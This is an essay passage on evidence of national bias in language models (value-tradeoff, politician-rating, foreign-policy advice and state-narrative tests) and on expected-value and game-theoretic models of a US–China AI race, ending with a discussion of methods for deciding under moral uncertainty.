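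Chance would produce a split at least that uneven about one time in eight, so the general pattern is unproven. Qwen was also the only model that ended up clearly favouring China. The untrained versions may have had preferences that the questions did not reveal, and much larger models may behave differently. Still, the text collection alone does not easily explain the Qwen result, which suggests that a developer can create a strong national slant, on purpose or not, and so could probably reduce one.

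### Rating politicians

People often ask chatbots who somebody is, but rarely whose life is worth more. In *Large Language Models Reflect the Ideology of their Creators*, Buyl, Rogiers and colleagues (2024) used the more common question. They asked a model to describe a political figure, such as Edward Snowden, in a prompt that didn't mention opinions. In a new conversation, they showed the same model its description and asked how the writer probably felt about the person, from "very negative" to "very positive". They did this for 3,991 figures with 19 models from 2024, in whichever of the UN's six official languages each model supported.

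How favourably the models described political figures depended on both the language of the question and the region of the model's maker. Models described supporters of the People's Republic more favourably when asked in Chinese. American models answering in English described Hong Kong opposition politicians and Chinese human rights activists more favourably than Chinese models answering in Chinese did, and the Chinese models described Soviet, North Korean, Russian and Chinese leaders more favourably. This comparison changes both the language and the maker, so it overstates the effect of the maker alone.

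Models from the same country also differed. Google's Gemini favoured figures associated with equality and the environment, while xAI's Grok favoured those associated with national sovereignty. Alibaba's model was more favourable to the United States and Europe than Baidu's was. Much of a model's outlook therefore can't be predicted from whether it is American or Chinese.

These ratings bear on the values claim, but only weakly on whose interests count, because someone who values every life equally can still think better of a human rights activist than of the official who jailed her.

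Later studies complicate the idea that models simply copy their makers. *Made-in China, Thinking in America* (2025) compared models' answers to moral questionnaires with those of Chinese and American people, and found that American values persist in Chinese models. This is compatible with Buyl and colleagues' result, because a model could agree with Americans on everyday morality and with Beijing on Hong Kong. Khan (2025), in *Randomness, Not Representation*, warns against assuming that a model which matches a culture on a few issues will match it on others, and shows that a narrow experiment can be misleading.

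*When AI Speaks, Whose Values Does It Express?* (2026) tested more recent Claude, GPT and Gemini models, including GPT-5.4, collecting 840 responses to ten personal dilemmas across ten countries. On average, the models' advice was more individualist than surveys of the local population would predict, and the gap was largest for Nigeria. Japan was the exception, because the models treated Japanese people as more traditional than they now are. A developer in California might think it neutral to tell a young woman in Lagos to marry whom she likes, while her parents might consider that advice American.

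### Advising governments and repeating their claims

Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2025) tested models as foreign-policy advisers in *Critical Foreign Policy Decisions (CFPD)-Benchmark*. The team, from a Washington think tank and the company Scale AI, wrote 400 scenarios and filled in different countries' names to make 66,473 questions, all in English. In one scenario, a country wants to get out of a border treaty and can either accept the treaty or send troops into the disputed area.

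The seven models dated from 2024. When the only options were force or no force, three of them (Gemini 1.5 Pro, the small Llama 3.1 and Alibaba's Qwen2) recommended force to the United States and Britain more than half the time. No model did so for China, India or Russia. The pattern was much the same when the researchers used only scenarios shared by all five countries.

It is unclear whom advice to attack favours. A model that gives it might be treating American force as more legitimate, or predicting what the United States usually does, and following the advice could get many Americans killed. Qwen2, a Chinese model, was the most likely to recommend that the United States use force. The test shows that changing a country's name changes the advice, which is worrying in a crisis, but it can't show that a model favours any country.

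Checks for state narratives have a clearer standard, because they look for false or misleading claims. In September 2025 the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) compared three models from the Chinese company DeepSeek with four American ones. According to NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*, the DeepSeek models repeated four times as many misleading Chinese Communist Party narratives as the American ones. iHLS reports that the test used 190 questions. DeepSeek V3.1 matched such narratives in 5 percent of its English answers and 12 percent of its Chinese ones, according to TechRepublic's *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers*.

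Language mattered even more for Kimi K2 Thinking, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of Kimi K2 Thinking* found that in late 2025 the model agreed with about 26 percent of the Party's talking points in Chinese and 7 percent in English. These figures can't be compared with DeepSeek's earlier ones because CAISI had since expanded its questions. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro*, from May 2026, gives results for capability and cost but none for narratives.

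CAISI had an interest in the result of its DeepSeek test. When it released the results, the US commerce secretary described the work as an evaluation of "American vs. adversary AI" and said it showed why relying on foreign AI was dangerous. The test also checks only for Chinese narratives, so a model that repeated every false statement by an American official could get a perfect score. A wider test would be better, but this one still shouldn't be dismissed, because Buyl and colleagues, who work at universities in Belgium and Spain, also found that Chinese models were more favourable to Chinese leaders.

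### What an impartial model would do

An impartial model's answers would depend on the facts of a case, not on which country is involved. Researchers can test this by changing the country while keeping the facts fixed, or the reverse.

| Test | Result that would suggest impartiality |
|---|---|
| Choosing between lives | The model saves the larger group whatever its nationality, and has no steady preference between equal groups |
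| Rating politicians | Invented politicians with the same record get the same rating, whatever their country |
| Advising governments | Two countries get each other's advice when they swap places in a scenario |
| Repeating state narratives | The model is equally accurate about false claims by every government |

The results would also have to hold when the wording, option order and language changed. Salnikov, Korzh and colleagues (2025) ran a similar test in *Geopolitical biases in LLMs*. They gave models rival American, British, Soviet and Chinese accounts of historical events and swapped the labels. The models favoured particular national accounts, and the labels affected their judgements. Telling the models to be unbiased helped little.

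An even split between equal groups is not enough to show that a model is impartial. A model that always answered "A" would produce one, but it would also fail to choose a hundred lives over one. An unequal result doesn't always show partiality either, because a model might favour a younger population to save more years of life. That can't explain GPT-4o's ten-to-one rate in favour of Japanese over American lives, since Americans are younger on average.

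A model's refusal to choose shows even less. *KillBench*, the company White Circle's own test of recent models, found that some models usually refused to choose between people in ordinary text but seldom refused when the answer had to fit a fixed data format. Businesses often use that format when they build AI into software. If a model refuses to divide scarce vaccine among countries, the decision falls to whatever default the programmers set.

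### What developers say they want

OpenAI's Model Spec, which sets out how its models should behave, tells them to be objective by default, describe competing views fairly and pursue no agenda of their own. The constitution that Anthropic published for Claude in January 2026 asks for even-handedness across political and religious divides. It also asks Claude to weigh the equal and fair treatment of people and, as adviser C would welcome, the interests of any non-human beings that matter morally. Neither document tells a model to put Americans first. Chinese developers instead aim for the "core socialist values" in their country's regulations, so some of the behaviour CAISI measured may be intended.

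If Claude Sonnet 4.5 really valued one Nigerian life as much as 18 American lives, that would be far from equal treatment. But that model came out before the constitution, so the result can't show whether the constitution works, though tests on later models could.

Values chosen for an AI in good faith can still reflect one country's outlook. Under Anthropic's constitution, Claude is meant to care about individual autonomy and checks on power. Most people in democracies would call these basic decency, but a Party official in Beijing might call them Western politics. Mazeika and colleagues tried to avoid imposing their own values by retraining a small Llama model to agree with a simulated citizens' assembly. The model's agreement with the assembly's majority rose from 73.2 to 90.6 percent, and its political bias fell. But the researchers built every simulated citizen from US census data and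 made each one a Democrat or a Republican, so the assembly represented only Americans.

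## Calculating whether to compete, yield or build jointly

In the opening example, the government could speed up or negotiate, but nobody asked what it would do if negotiation failed. In 2024 a pseudonymous blogger posted a small computer simulation that addresses this question for the United States and China. The inputs are guesses, and some are out of date, so the results are not a forecast. But the simulation is simple enough to rebuild by hand, so each adviser can enter her own values.

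### Three options and a formula

The United States can race to build transformative AI, here meaning AI that changes the world about as much as industrialisation did. It can yield by stopping and leaving China to build it. Or it can try to persuade China to join a single international project with no rival. The blogger gave extinction a value of 0 and the future after a successful joint project a value of 1.

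| What happens | Chance of catastrophe | Value without a catastrophe | Value after allowing for the risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| US wins a race | 10% | 0.95 | 0.855 |
| China wins a race | 20% | 0.80 | 0.640 |
| US yields | 15% | 0.85 | 0.7225 |
| Joint project | 2% | 1 | 0.980 |

The blogger chose these risk figures to suit a typical reader and personally put the chance of catastrophe at about 55 percent. The values reflect a belief that most governments would fall well short of the best future, so it matters only moderately which one wins.

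If *p* is the chance that the United States wins the race, racing is worth

*p*(0.90)(0.95) + (1 − *p*)(0.80)(0.80) = 0.64 + 0.215*p*.

The simulation averaged 0.754 for racing and 0.722 for yielding. The blogger did not report *p*, but the formula gives 0.754 only if *p* is about 0.53.

Racing came out ahead, which surprised the blogger, but only by a tiny margin. If the risk after yielding were 11 percent instead of 15, or the future after yielding were worth 0.89 instead of 0.85, yielding would come out ahead.

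### The break-even probability

Suppose the United States gives up racing to try for a joint project, and yields if the attempt fails. The break-even probability is the chance of success, *q*, at which this is worth exactly as much as competing:

*q*(0.98) + (1 − *q*)(0.7225) = 0.754.

This gives *q* = (0.754 − 0.7225)/(0.98 − 0.7225), or about 12 percent. Using the simulation's own average for yielding gives nearly 13 percent. The blogger tested only 10 and 20 percent chances of success. Advocating a joint project was slightly worse than racing at 10 percent and better at 20 percent. The blogger then wrote in the post's summary that a joint project was worth advocating if the chance was at least 20 percent, which would wrongly discourage someone who thought the chance was 15 percent.

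The original values are roughly adviser B's, since they give no extra weight to Americans. Advisers A and C can keep the same risks but use different values. For illustration, adviser A might assign 1 to an American win, 0.2 to a Chinese win or to yielding, and 0.7 to a joint project. Adviser C might assign 0.1 to a future led by either state and 0.3 to a joint project, because she thinks animals and digital minds might get some consideration in a slower project with more people involved.

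| Adviser | Racing | Yielding | Successful joint project | Break-even probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (national view) | 0.552 | 0.170 | 0.686 | 74% |
| B (humanity-wide view) | 0.754 | 0.7225 | 0.980 | 12% |
| C (sentientist view) | 0.0853 | 0.0850 | 0.294 | 0.1% |

A 30 percent chance of a joint project is therefore more than enough for advisers B and C but far too low for adviser A, although all three accept the same forecast. Adviser A's answer depends heavily on the value of 0.7 she gives a joint project. If she gave it less than about 0.56, she would prefer racing even to a joint project that was certain to succeed. Adviser C's answer depends less on the value she gives a joint project. If she thought it would treat animals as badly as either state would, and gave it only 0.1, her break-even probability would still be about 2 percent, because the joint project is safer.

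Now suppose the chance of catastrophe is 50 percent whoever wins the race, with the other risks unchanged. Adviser A's value for racing falls to 0.312 and her break-even probability falls to about 28 percent. Advisers B and C would rather yield than race, so they would give up racing even with no chance of a joint project. The new forecast moves adviser A most of the way towards the others without changing whom she cares about.

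However, this assumes that the race itself causes most of the danger. If alignment is just very difficult, yielding and building jointly would be riskier too. If the risk is 45 percent after yielding and 20 percent for a joint project, adviser A's break-even probability is about 45 percent.

### How likely an American win is

The 53 percent chance of an American win comes from a fault in the simulation. The blogger assumed that China was about a year behind, but drew each country's date for transformative AI separately from a range spanning decades. One run might have the United States building it in 2031 and China in 2050, and another the reverse, even though the technology should be about equally hard for both countries to build. These random gaps are so large that a one-year lead has little effect on who wins.

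A commenter suggested making China's date depend on the American one, with an average lag of one year and a standard deviation of one year. The United States would then win about 84 percent of the time. The blogger later linked the two dates and reported almost no change in the results, so the link must have been much looser than the one the commenter suggested.

Estimates of the present lead also vary. Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* estimated in November 2025 that the United States had ten times China's computing power, which gave it a lead of one to two years. The estimates of model quality cited earlier suggest a lead of about seven months. With a standard deviation of one year, a seven-month lead gives the United States a 72 percent chance of winning.

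| Assumption about the lead | *p* | A's break-even | B's break-even | C's break-even |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate dates, as in the simulation | 53% | 74% | 12% | 0.1% |
| Seven months, linked dates | 72% | None | 28% | 1% |
| One year, linked dates | 84% | None | 38% | 2% |

"None" means that adviser A prefers racing even to a guaranteed joint project, which happens when *p* passes 71 percent. Correcting the fault therefore greatly strengthens the national case for racing, although nobody can estimate *p* well enough to tell 70 percent from 73.

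Her answer also assumes that a win lasts. The simulation gives the whole future to whichever country finishes first, but an article in Lawfare argues that AI competition has no finish line and that rivals quickly copy what the leader learns. *'Winning' AI Arms Races* lists what a winner could do before its rival caught up. It could sabotage or bomb the rival's programme, which could start a war. It could also share the technology or simply enjoy a year of rapid growth, but either choice would let the rival draw level.

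Mateusz, writing for the research group Convergence Analysis, adds that even a vast advantage may not let a country impose its will, as the United States found in Vietnam and Afghanistan. If adviser A values an American win at 0.8 instead of 1 for these reasons, and *p* is 72 percent, she again prefers a guaranteed joint project to racing. Her break-even probability is then 76 percent.

### What the simulation leaves out

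In the simulation, China hardly responds to what the United States does. If the United States yields, China always builds transformative AI, and takes about four years longer. A critic objected that if one country slows down, the other may well slow down too. Speeding up could likewise lead the other to speed up. Mateusz points out that the Manhattan Project and the bombing of Hiroshima and Nagasaki prompted the Soviet Union to build its own bomb. He therefore treats whether American supremacy would be good as a separate question from whether racing is the best way to pursue American values once rivals react.

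The simulation also leaves out war. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) warns that the United States could lose a race, help create an AI that escapes human control, or provoke a conflict that might turn nuclear. The simulation includes only the first two dangers. If racing also brought a 5 percent chance of a war as bad as extinction, adviser B would prefer yielding. Adviser A would prefer racing unless that chance exceeded about 69 percent, because she thinks so poorly of a future led by China.

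The blogger assumed that a joint project would take about 20 years longer than an American race, but didn't count the delay as a harm. On the earlier estimate, which counts only people alive today, each year of delay has to cut the risk of extinction by about 0.75 percentage points to be worthwhile, so a 20-year delay would have to cut it by 15. The joint project cuts it by about 13 points compared with racing, just short of that. If future people count as well, the delay matters very little.

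Finally, some people would not treat extinction as the worst outcome. The blogger admitted to being anxiously unsure whether these futures would be better than extinction. Suppose adviser C thinks either state would spread so much suffering that its future is worth −0.1. If both race risks are 50 percent, racing scores −0.05 and yielding −0.085, so she prefers racing because it is more likely to kill everyone. She could object that survivors might one day repair a bad future, but then she should have scored that future above −0.1. Others might score a loss of control above zero, since it need not mean extinction and an AI civilisation might contain good lives. Every risky option would then score higher.

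### Whether the race is a prisoner's dilemma

One commenter thought the biggest omission was game theory, because the blogger had worked out what one country should do while treating the other's choice as fixed. The commenter saw the race as a prisoner's dilemma, in which each country does better by racing whatever the other does. If each calculates its best move separately, both race and end up worse off than if both had held back.

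*The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* finds this structure in the familiar argument that if we don't build it, they will, and disputes that it fits. Whether it fits depends on what governments want. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) gets a prisoner's dilemma by defining a country's security as

*own capability* − *ψ* × *rival's capability*,

where *ψ* is a positive number that measures the rivalry. A country that pauses while its rival continues always loses security on this definition, so both countries reduce safety to the minimum. But the formula has no term for losing control of AI. The paper treats that danger as more distant than domination by a rival, and a government that disagreed would not have these preferences.

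Katzke and Futerman (2025), in *The Manhattan Trap*, argue that a race to superintelligence is a trust dilemma, in which each side prefers to hold back if the other does, but to race if the other races. In their example, the United States sees a 10 percent chance of losing control if it builds superintelligence, and a 20 percent chance that China will build it if the United States does not. It considers both outcomes equally bad, so building is safer. Holding back would be safer if the United States trusted China enough to put the chance of China building it below 10 percent.

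The simulation's numbers can produce either a prisoner's dilemma or a trust dilemma. Suppose adviser A considers cheating on a joint project, and assumes that cheating would guarantee an American win at the usual 10 percent risk of catastrophe. Cheating scores 0.90 and cooperating 0.686, so she cheats. If China races, she races too, because racing scores 0.552 and not racing scores 0.17. This makes her situation a prisoner's dilemma. But if the risk of catastrophe is above about 31 percent, cheating scores less than cooperating, and she is in a trust dilemma instead. Adviser B is in a trust dilemma even at 10 percent risk, because successful cheating scores only 0.855 for her, against 0.98 for the joint project.

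A commenter on *The Manhattan Trap* worries that mutual restraint may be best for the citizens of both countries while cheating is best for a state that wants power. A government that claims to act as its citizens' trustee can't use the state's desire for power to justify a race.

Two sides in a prisoner's dilemma can avoid a race if they face the dilemma repeatedly. Suppose each side gets 3 points per round when both hold back, 1 when both race, and 5 when it cheats while the other holds back. If one act of cheating would end cooperation for good, holding back earns at least as many expected points as cheating whenever the chance of another round is at least 50 percent. The threat of punishment is a much weaker deterrent if the first side to cheat successfully could gain a decisive strategic advantage, since there might be no later round in which to punish it.

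*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models a gradual AI race between two firms, each of which can see what the other has built and respond. The firms choose how fast to develop AI, while safety research advances at a steady fraction of their top speed. Once the leader's AI gets ahead of safety research, both firms face a risk of a disaster that would permanently end their profits. The firms race if this risk is low and hold back if it is high. At intermediate levels of risk, they may do either, depending on what each expects of the other.

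Suppose profits would grow by 20 percent a year if both firms raced, and safety advances at half their top speed. Keeping pace with safety would halve that growth, reducing it by 10 percentage points a year. If the firms start out tied, both do better by keeping pace when racing carries an effective risk of disaster above about 10 percent a year. The firms care only about their own profits, and restraint would be easier if they also counted the harm to everyone else. Fudenberg and Koh find that restraint is harder to sustain when firms can hide what they have built, because a firm that cheats can gain a larger lead before anyone responds. They think the results might also apply to the United States and China.

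### Whether a close race favours a truce

After the Chinese company DeepSeek released a strong model in early 2025, many Americans concluded that the United States had to race harder. In the Lawfare article *DeepSeek Points Toward U.S.-China Cooperation, Not a Race*, Goldstein and Salib (2025) drew the opposite conclusion. They imagine a ten-mile footrace in which the winner gets $50 million and the loser is shot. A runner who starts half a mile from the finish, against an opponent with all ten miles to go, might as well run. But if both runners start at the beginning and can agree to cancel the race, they should.

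The argument doesn't depend on concern for foreigners, so it is especially useful to adviser A. When *p* is 53 percent, she values a guaranteed joint project at 0.686 and racing at 0.552. A Chinese adviser with mirror-image values puts the joint project at 0.686 and racing at about 0.47, so both would sign. At 84 percent, the Chinese adviser would be even more willing to sign, but adviser A would no longer want to. Both would be more willing if they disliked large gambles.

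*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026), which has not been peer reviewed, seems to contradict this. In its model, two states each choose whether to race or pause, and racing carries a 15 percent risk of catastrophe. The result depends on the gap between the states, the size of the winner's advantage, the harm from losing control and how sure anyone can be that superintelligence is possible. The states are most tempted to race when they are nearly level, because cutting corners is then most likely to decide who wins. Both still prefer to pause if the harm from losing control is large enough, and the smaller the winner's advantage, the less harm is needed.

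The two arguments are compatible because they answer different questions. Goldstein and Salib compare a race with a truce that both sides keep, while Roussel and colleagues ask whether each side would keep it. A truce may be most valuable to both countries when they are near parity, but that may also be when each has the most to gain by breaking it.

Goldstein and Salib also argue that a small gain is worth less to a country when the countries are nearly level than when it is already well ahead. This is true if the rewards of a lead grow faster as the lead gets larger, but not if the slightly stronger side wins everything, because the gain that breaks the tie then matters most.

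A close race makes monitoring essential. Goldstein and Salib propose a joint laboratory with an American and a Chinese chief executive and equal control for both governments. If it had the best AI, inspectors could worry less about other laboratories. Goldstein and Salib cite New START, the US–Russian treaty on nuclear weapons, as a precedent for inspection, though they admit that its inspections have broken down. Katzke and Futerman think inspectors could easily tell a superintelligence project from civilian AI, but this is less plausible now that companies sell their most capable models to the public.

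The United States can attempt a joint project without pausing first. One commenter who favours an international project said he would keep competing until China signed, partly because a promise to stop would remove China's reason to negotiate. If the attempt fails, the United States then races instead of yielding. Suppose *p* is 53 percent and a failed attempt would lower it by five points, perhaps because officials slowed some work as a sign of good faith. Adviser B's break-even probability falls from 12 percent to about 5, and adviser A's from 74 percent to about 22. But if *p* is already above 71 percent, adviser A still prefers to race.

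## Deciding when it is unclear which value system is right

Someone can know all the arguments for putting compatriots first, for counting every human equally and for counting every being that can feel, and still not know which view is right. Philosophers call this moral uncertainty, which is doubt about what matters that would remain even if we knew all the facts. In *Moral Uncertainty* (2020), MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord give the example of a government that knows exactly what a carbon tax would do. The tax would make people today poorer and people in the future better off, and the ministers have to decide without knowing how to weigh one group against the other.

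A minister choosing between competing in AI and attempting a joint project may be in the same position. Suppose the attempt has a 30 percent chance of success, her government yields if it fails, and her credence (degree of confidence) in each view is one third. The first row of the table shows how much better competing scores than the joint attempt on each view, based on the simulation's figures.

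| Method | National | Humanity-wide | Sentientist | Average | Better option |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Add the scores as they stand | +0.227 | −0.046 | −0.062 | +0.040 | Competing |
| Give each view an equal say | +1 | −1 | −1 | −0.33 | Joint attempt |
| Multiply the sentientist stakes by ten | +0.227 | −0.046 | −0.62 | −0.146 | Joint attempt |

The forecast and the credences are the same in every row, so the minister's decision depends on how she combines the three views.

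### Following the likeliest view

The simplest rule is to act on whichever view seems most likely to be right, which philosophers call My Favourite Theory. *In defence of my favourite theory* (Gustafsson and Torpman, 2014) argues that this rule leads to consistent choices over time and never requires comparing how much is at stake under different views.

Suppose the minister has 40 percent credence in the national view and 30 percent in each of the other two. Under the rule she competes, although she thinks there is a 60 percent chance that competing is the worse option. If she had counted the other two as versions of a single impartial view, that view would have had 60 percent and she would have attempted the joint project. Her policy under the rule therefore depends on how she groups the views.

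Gustafsson and Torpman would count two views as one only if the person choosing between them was certain that they would never disagree in practice. The humanity-wide and sentientist views disagree about chicken farms, so they would count as separate. But MacAskill and colleagues point out that this test divides views very finely. Someone might be 98 percent sure that the worst-off deserve priority but unsure how much, and so have 1 percent credence in each of 98 versions. She would then have to follow any rival view in which she had 2 percent credence.

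Gustafsson later gave up the rule for a different reason. *Second Thoughts About My Favourite Theory* (Gustafsson 2022) describes someone who is evenly split between two views and expects a new argument to favour one of them, without knowing which. The argument will move her to 60–40. She will then choose between a bold policy, worth 5 on the view she then favours and 1 on the other, and a cautious policy, worth 4 on both. Under My Favourite Theory, she will choose the bold policy either way. Whichever view is true, there is a 60 percent chance that the argument will favour it, so the bold policy is worth 0.6 × 5 + 0.4 × 1 = 3.4 on average, and she can see in advance that the cautious policy would do better on both views.

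### Weighing each view by its stakes

The main alternative is to maximise expected choiceworthiness. Choiceworthiness is the strength of the reasons for an option according to a particular view. For each option, the minister multiplies its choiceworthiness under each view by her credence in that view and adds the results. She then picks the option with the highest total.

Makins (2025), in *Suppositional Desires and Rational Choice Under Moral Uncertainty*, illustrates this with a lottery winner who is 60 percent confident that she should favour her family and 40 percent confident that she should do the most good for anyone. On the family view, giving the money to relatives scores 60 and giving it to a malaria charity scores 40. On the impartial view, the scores are 10 and 1,000. Weighted by her confidence in each view, the charity scores 424 and the family 40, so she should give to the charity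 even though she thinks the family view is more likely to be right.

People already reason like this about facts. In a review of *Moral Uncertainty*, by William MacAskill, Krister Bykvist and Toby Ord, Rosenqvist (2024) describes neighbours who wanted some rats killed and saw nothing morally wrong with it because they were sure rats have no moral standing. Even if they were 99.9 percent sure, killing a rat carried a 0.1 percent chance of killing a creature with moral standing. Yet they would never have put out poison with a 0.1 percent chance of killing a child. Rosenqvist thinks the two risks are comparable.

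If the minister is unsure whether to count AI systems, she may not know whether her doubt is about what they feel or about which feelings matter. MacAskill and colleagues discuss a similar doubt about chickens and argue that it would be odd if the right decision depended on which kind of doubt it was.

If one option beats another on every view, the minister can reject the worse one without a rule for deciding between the views. Suppose the government keeps competing while it negotiates, and a failed negotiation would lower its chance of winning from 53 to 48 percent. Negotiating while competing still scores higher than only competing, by 0.566 to 0.552 on the national view, 0.814 to 0.754 on the humanity-wide view and 0.148 to 0.085 on the sentientist view. But if her country is already very likely to win, only competing scores higher on the national view, and she needs a rule again.

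### Why there is no agreed exchange rate

The first row of the table adds 0.227 and −0.046 as if they were in the same unit. But the unit and zero point of each view's scores are arbitrary, so multiplying all of a view's scores by ten doesn't change what it recommends. Gustafsson compares the problem to currencies. Dollars and yen have an exchange rate even though there is no world currency, but moral views usually have no exchange rate, and any rate we choose seems arbitrary.

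One solution is to find something that two views value equally. The humanity-wide and sentientist views, for example, can agree on the value of a human life. MacAskill and colleagues imagine a world of 100 humans and 800 animals. If a human life is worth 1 on both views, and an animal's life is worth half as much on the sentientist view, the world is worth 100 on the humanity-wide view and 500 on the sentientist view. Tarsney argues in *Intertheoretic value comparison* (2018) that views with enough principles in common often allow precise comparisons like this one.

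But two views can agree on one case and still have no single exchange rate between them. Suppose a drug would give someone nine more years of life. A view that adds up years values this at nine units whatever her age. A view that gives priority to shorter lives by taking the square root of each lifespan values it at √25 − √16 = 1 unit if she is 16, but only √73 − √64 ≈ 0.54 units if she is 64. One unit on the second view therefore equals nine units on the first if she is 16, but about 17 if she is 64.

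It is also unclear how to compare the stakes of the national and humanity-wide views. Suppose the minister used to count a compatriot five times as much as a foreigner and now thinks that everyone might count equally. This could mean that compatriots matter only as much as she thought foreigners did, or that foreigners matter as much as she thought compatriots did. Both versions rank every policy identically, but the stakes are five times as large in the second. If the score is −0.046 on the first version, it is −0.23 on the second, which lowers the average over the three views from +0.040 to −0.022 and makes the joint attempt the better choice.

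MacAskill and colleagues would let her divide her credence between the two versions. If she splits it equally, competing again has the higher average value, by 0.009. But this average can depend on which view's unit she holds fixed, as in Brian Tomasik's puzzle about the worth of a chicken.

### When one view takes over

The joint attempt is the better choice if the sentientist stakes are at least about three times as large, and they could easily be much larger. Suppose the two impartial views agree on the value of a human life, and a future contains a trillion digital minds with as much capacity for welfare as people. Humans are then less than 1 percent of what counts on the sentientist view.

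The next table shows how confident the minister would have to be in the sentientist view for the joint attempt to win, if she split the rest of her credence equally between the other two views.

| Sentientist stakes multiplied by | Credence needed for the joint attempt to win |
|---|---|
| 1 | 59% |
| 10 | 13% |
| 100 | 1.4% |
| 1,000 | 0.15% |

A view with enormous stakes can determine the decision even when the person deciding thinks it is almost certainly false. Philosophers call this swamping. MacAskill and colleagues discuss an extreme case from Brian Hedden, in which a policy would raise the world's population from 6 billion to 24 billion but halve average happiness. If one unit of total happiness is worth as much as one unit of average happiness, the policy wins unless we are more than 99.9999999916 percent sure that only the average matters.

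MacAskill and colleagues reply that unlikely dangers should sometimes determine a decision. Before the first atomic test, the physicist Edward Teller suggested that the explosion might ignite the atmosphere. Nobody would have wanted his colleagues to ignore this just because it was improbable. The physicists could calculate how worried to be, but nobody knows how to do that for the claim that digital minds matter. The minister may have to act on a 1 percent credence when she has no good reason to choose 1 percent over 0.1 percent.

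Infinite stakes are a worse problem. If she gives any credence both to a view on which surrendering sovereignty is infinitely wrong and to one on which it is infinitely right, the expected value of surrendering it is undefined. MacAskill and colleagues admit that nobody has fully solved this problem, but it also arises from uncertainty about ordinary facts. For example, there might be a tiny chance that going to church earns infinite happiness.

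### Giving each view an equal say

If there is no true exchange rate, the minister could choose one that gives equal influence to views held with equal credence. The philosopher Ted Lockhart proposed treating all views' best options as equally good and their worst options as equally bad. MacAskill and colleagues object that this gives too much influence to views that divide everything into permissible and forbidden. Suppose such a view forbids all lying, and its rival is a utilitarian view whose worst outcome is 10 billion lives of agony. Lockhart's proposal would make one lie as bad as those 10 billion lives. Someone with even 0.000001 percent credence in the first view would then be wrong to lie to a murderer to save her family.

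They prefer to equalise how widely each view's scores are spread. For each view, the minister subtracts the average score from every option's score and divides by the standard deviation, as teachers do when comparing marks from different exams. She then weights the results by her credence in each view.

With only two options, this becomes a simple vote. The national view's 0.227 counts the same as the humanity-wide view's 0.046, and the joint attempt wins by two views to one. Adding a third option restores some information about how strongly each view prefers one option to another, but it creates another problem. Suppose the government could also bomb the rival's data centres, which scores 0.4 on the national view, 0.1 on the humanity-wide view and 0.01 on the sentientist view.

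| Third option | Score for competing | Score for joint attempt | Score for third option |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yielding | 0.15 | **0.85** | −1.00 |
| Bombing the rival's data centres | **0.68** | 0.30 | −0.98 |

Adding bombing to the list makes competing win, even though bombing itself comes last. Bombing is so bad on the humanity-wide view that the difference between competing and the joint attempt looks trivial by comparison. MacAskill and colleagues know that adding an option can change their method's result in this way, and they tentatively accept it because scoring every conceivable option would be impossible. A minister using the method should therefore leave out options that nobody would seriously consider.

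Some people who hold the national view would say only that competing is better, not how much better. MacAskill and colleagues would then score each option by how many other options rank below it and how many rank above it. Rosenqvist wonders whether it would be simpler to ask those people for a more precise view.

### Letting imagined delegates bargain

In 2009 Nick Bostrom described an approach he was developing with Toby Ord. The minister imagines a parliament in which each view has delegates in proportion to her credence in it, and the delegates bargain before they vote. The option with the most votes always wins, but the delegates bargain as if an option with 40 percent of the votes had a 40 percent chance of winning, so even a small group has something to offer.

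If the parliament had to decide only between competing and the joint attempt, the joint attempt would win by two views to one. But suppose it also had to decide whether companies may create AI workers that can feel. The sentientist delegates might care far more about this than about the joint attempt, and vote for competing if the national delegates supported a ban on creating such workers. This is like trade between real groups, but it happens in one person's head.

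No one needs an exchange rate between views, because each delegate compares only how much the two decisions matter on her own view. But the result depends on what else is on the agenda and on what happens if the delegates can't agree. The minister also has to guess what deal they would reach, and her guess might be biased toward the deal she wants.

### Whose credences an official should use

Makins suggests avoiding the problem of exchange rates by asking how much we would want each option if a given view were true. This suits a lottery winner giving away her own money. But a minister is risking other people's lives, and it is not obvious that her desires, or even her credences, should count for more than anyone else's.

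Whether we use the public's credences or hers can determine which policy is favoured. Suppose that citizens' credences average 70 percent in the national view, 25 percent in the humanity-wide view and 5 percent in the sentientist view, while hers are 10, 45 and 45. Adding the unadjusted scores favours competing by 0.144 with the public's credences and the joint attempt by 0.026 with hers. Giving each view an equal say also favours competing with the public's credences and the joint attempt with hers.

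One answer is that she should use the public's credences. On the trusteeship claim, she holds power on behalf of her citizens, who did not lend it to her to act on her private philosophy. They can't check whether she really has 45 percent credence in the sentientist view, the way they can check her forecasts against events. If ministers used their own credences, a country's AI policy could also reverse whenever a minister with different philosophical views took office.

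The other answer is that she has to use her own. The politician Edmund Burke told the voters of Bristol in 1774 that a representative owes them his judgement as well as his hard work, and betrays them if he gives it up for their opinion. Even if the public thought that foreigners didn't matter at all, a poll would not excuse an official who helped to harm them. Foreigners, future people and animals have no vote, so a rule of following the public protects them only as far as voters care about them.

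The public's credences are also hard to determine. If 70 percent of people in a poll support the national view, most of them may be certain of it, which is different from the average citizen being 70 percent sure. People who are certain have no doubts to hedge against, so they may see a compromise between the views as a failure to do what they voted for. No public has voted on an exchange rate between the views, either.

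Separating benefits from harms resolves part of the disagreement. A minister can follow the public's values when she decides how to spend its money or share out the gains from AI. But citizens can't authorise her to do something to foreigners that they have no right to do themselves, so whether a risk to foreigners is permissible doesn't depend only on citizens' credences about which values are right. If she still thinks the public is badly wrong, she can argue with it openly or resign, which is more honest than privately changing the weight given to each value system.

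### When the answer always favours the judge's country

All these methods leave room for people to get the answer they want. A minister who wanted to compete could add the scores without considering the exchange rate. If she had promised to give each view an equal say, she could add bombing to the list of options. She might do either without realising it. In a well-known 1954 study, students from Princeton and Dartmouth watched a film of a rough football game between their universities. The Princeton students noticed about twice as many fouls by the Dartmouth team as the Dartmouth students noticed.

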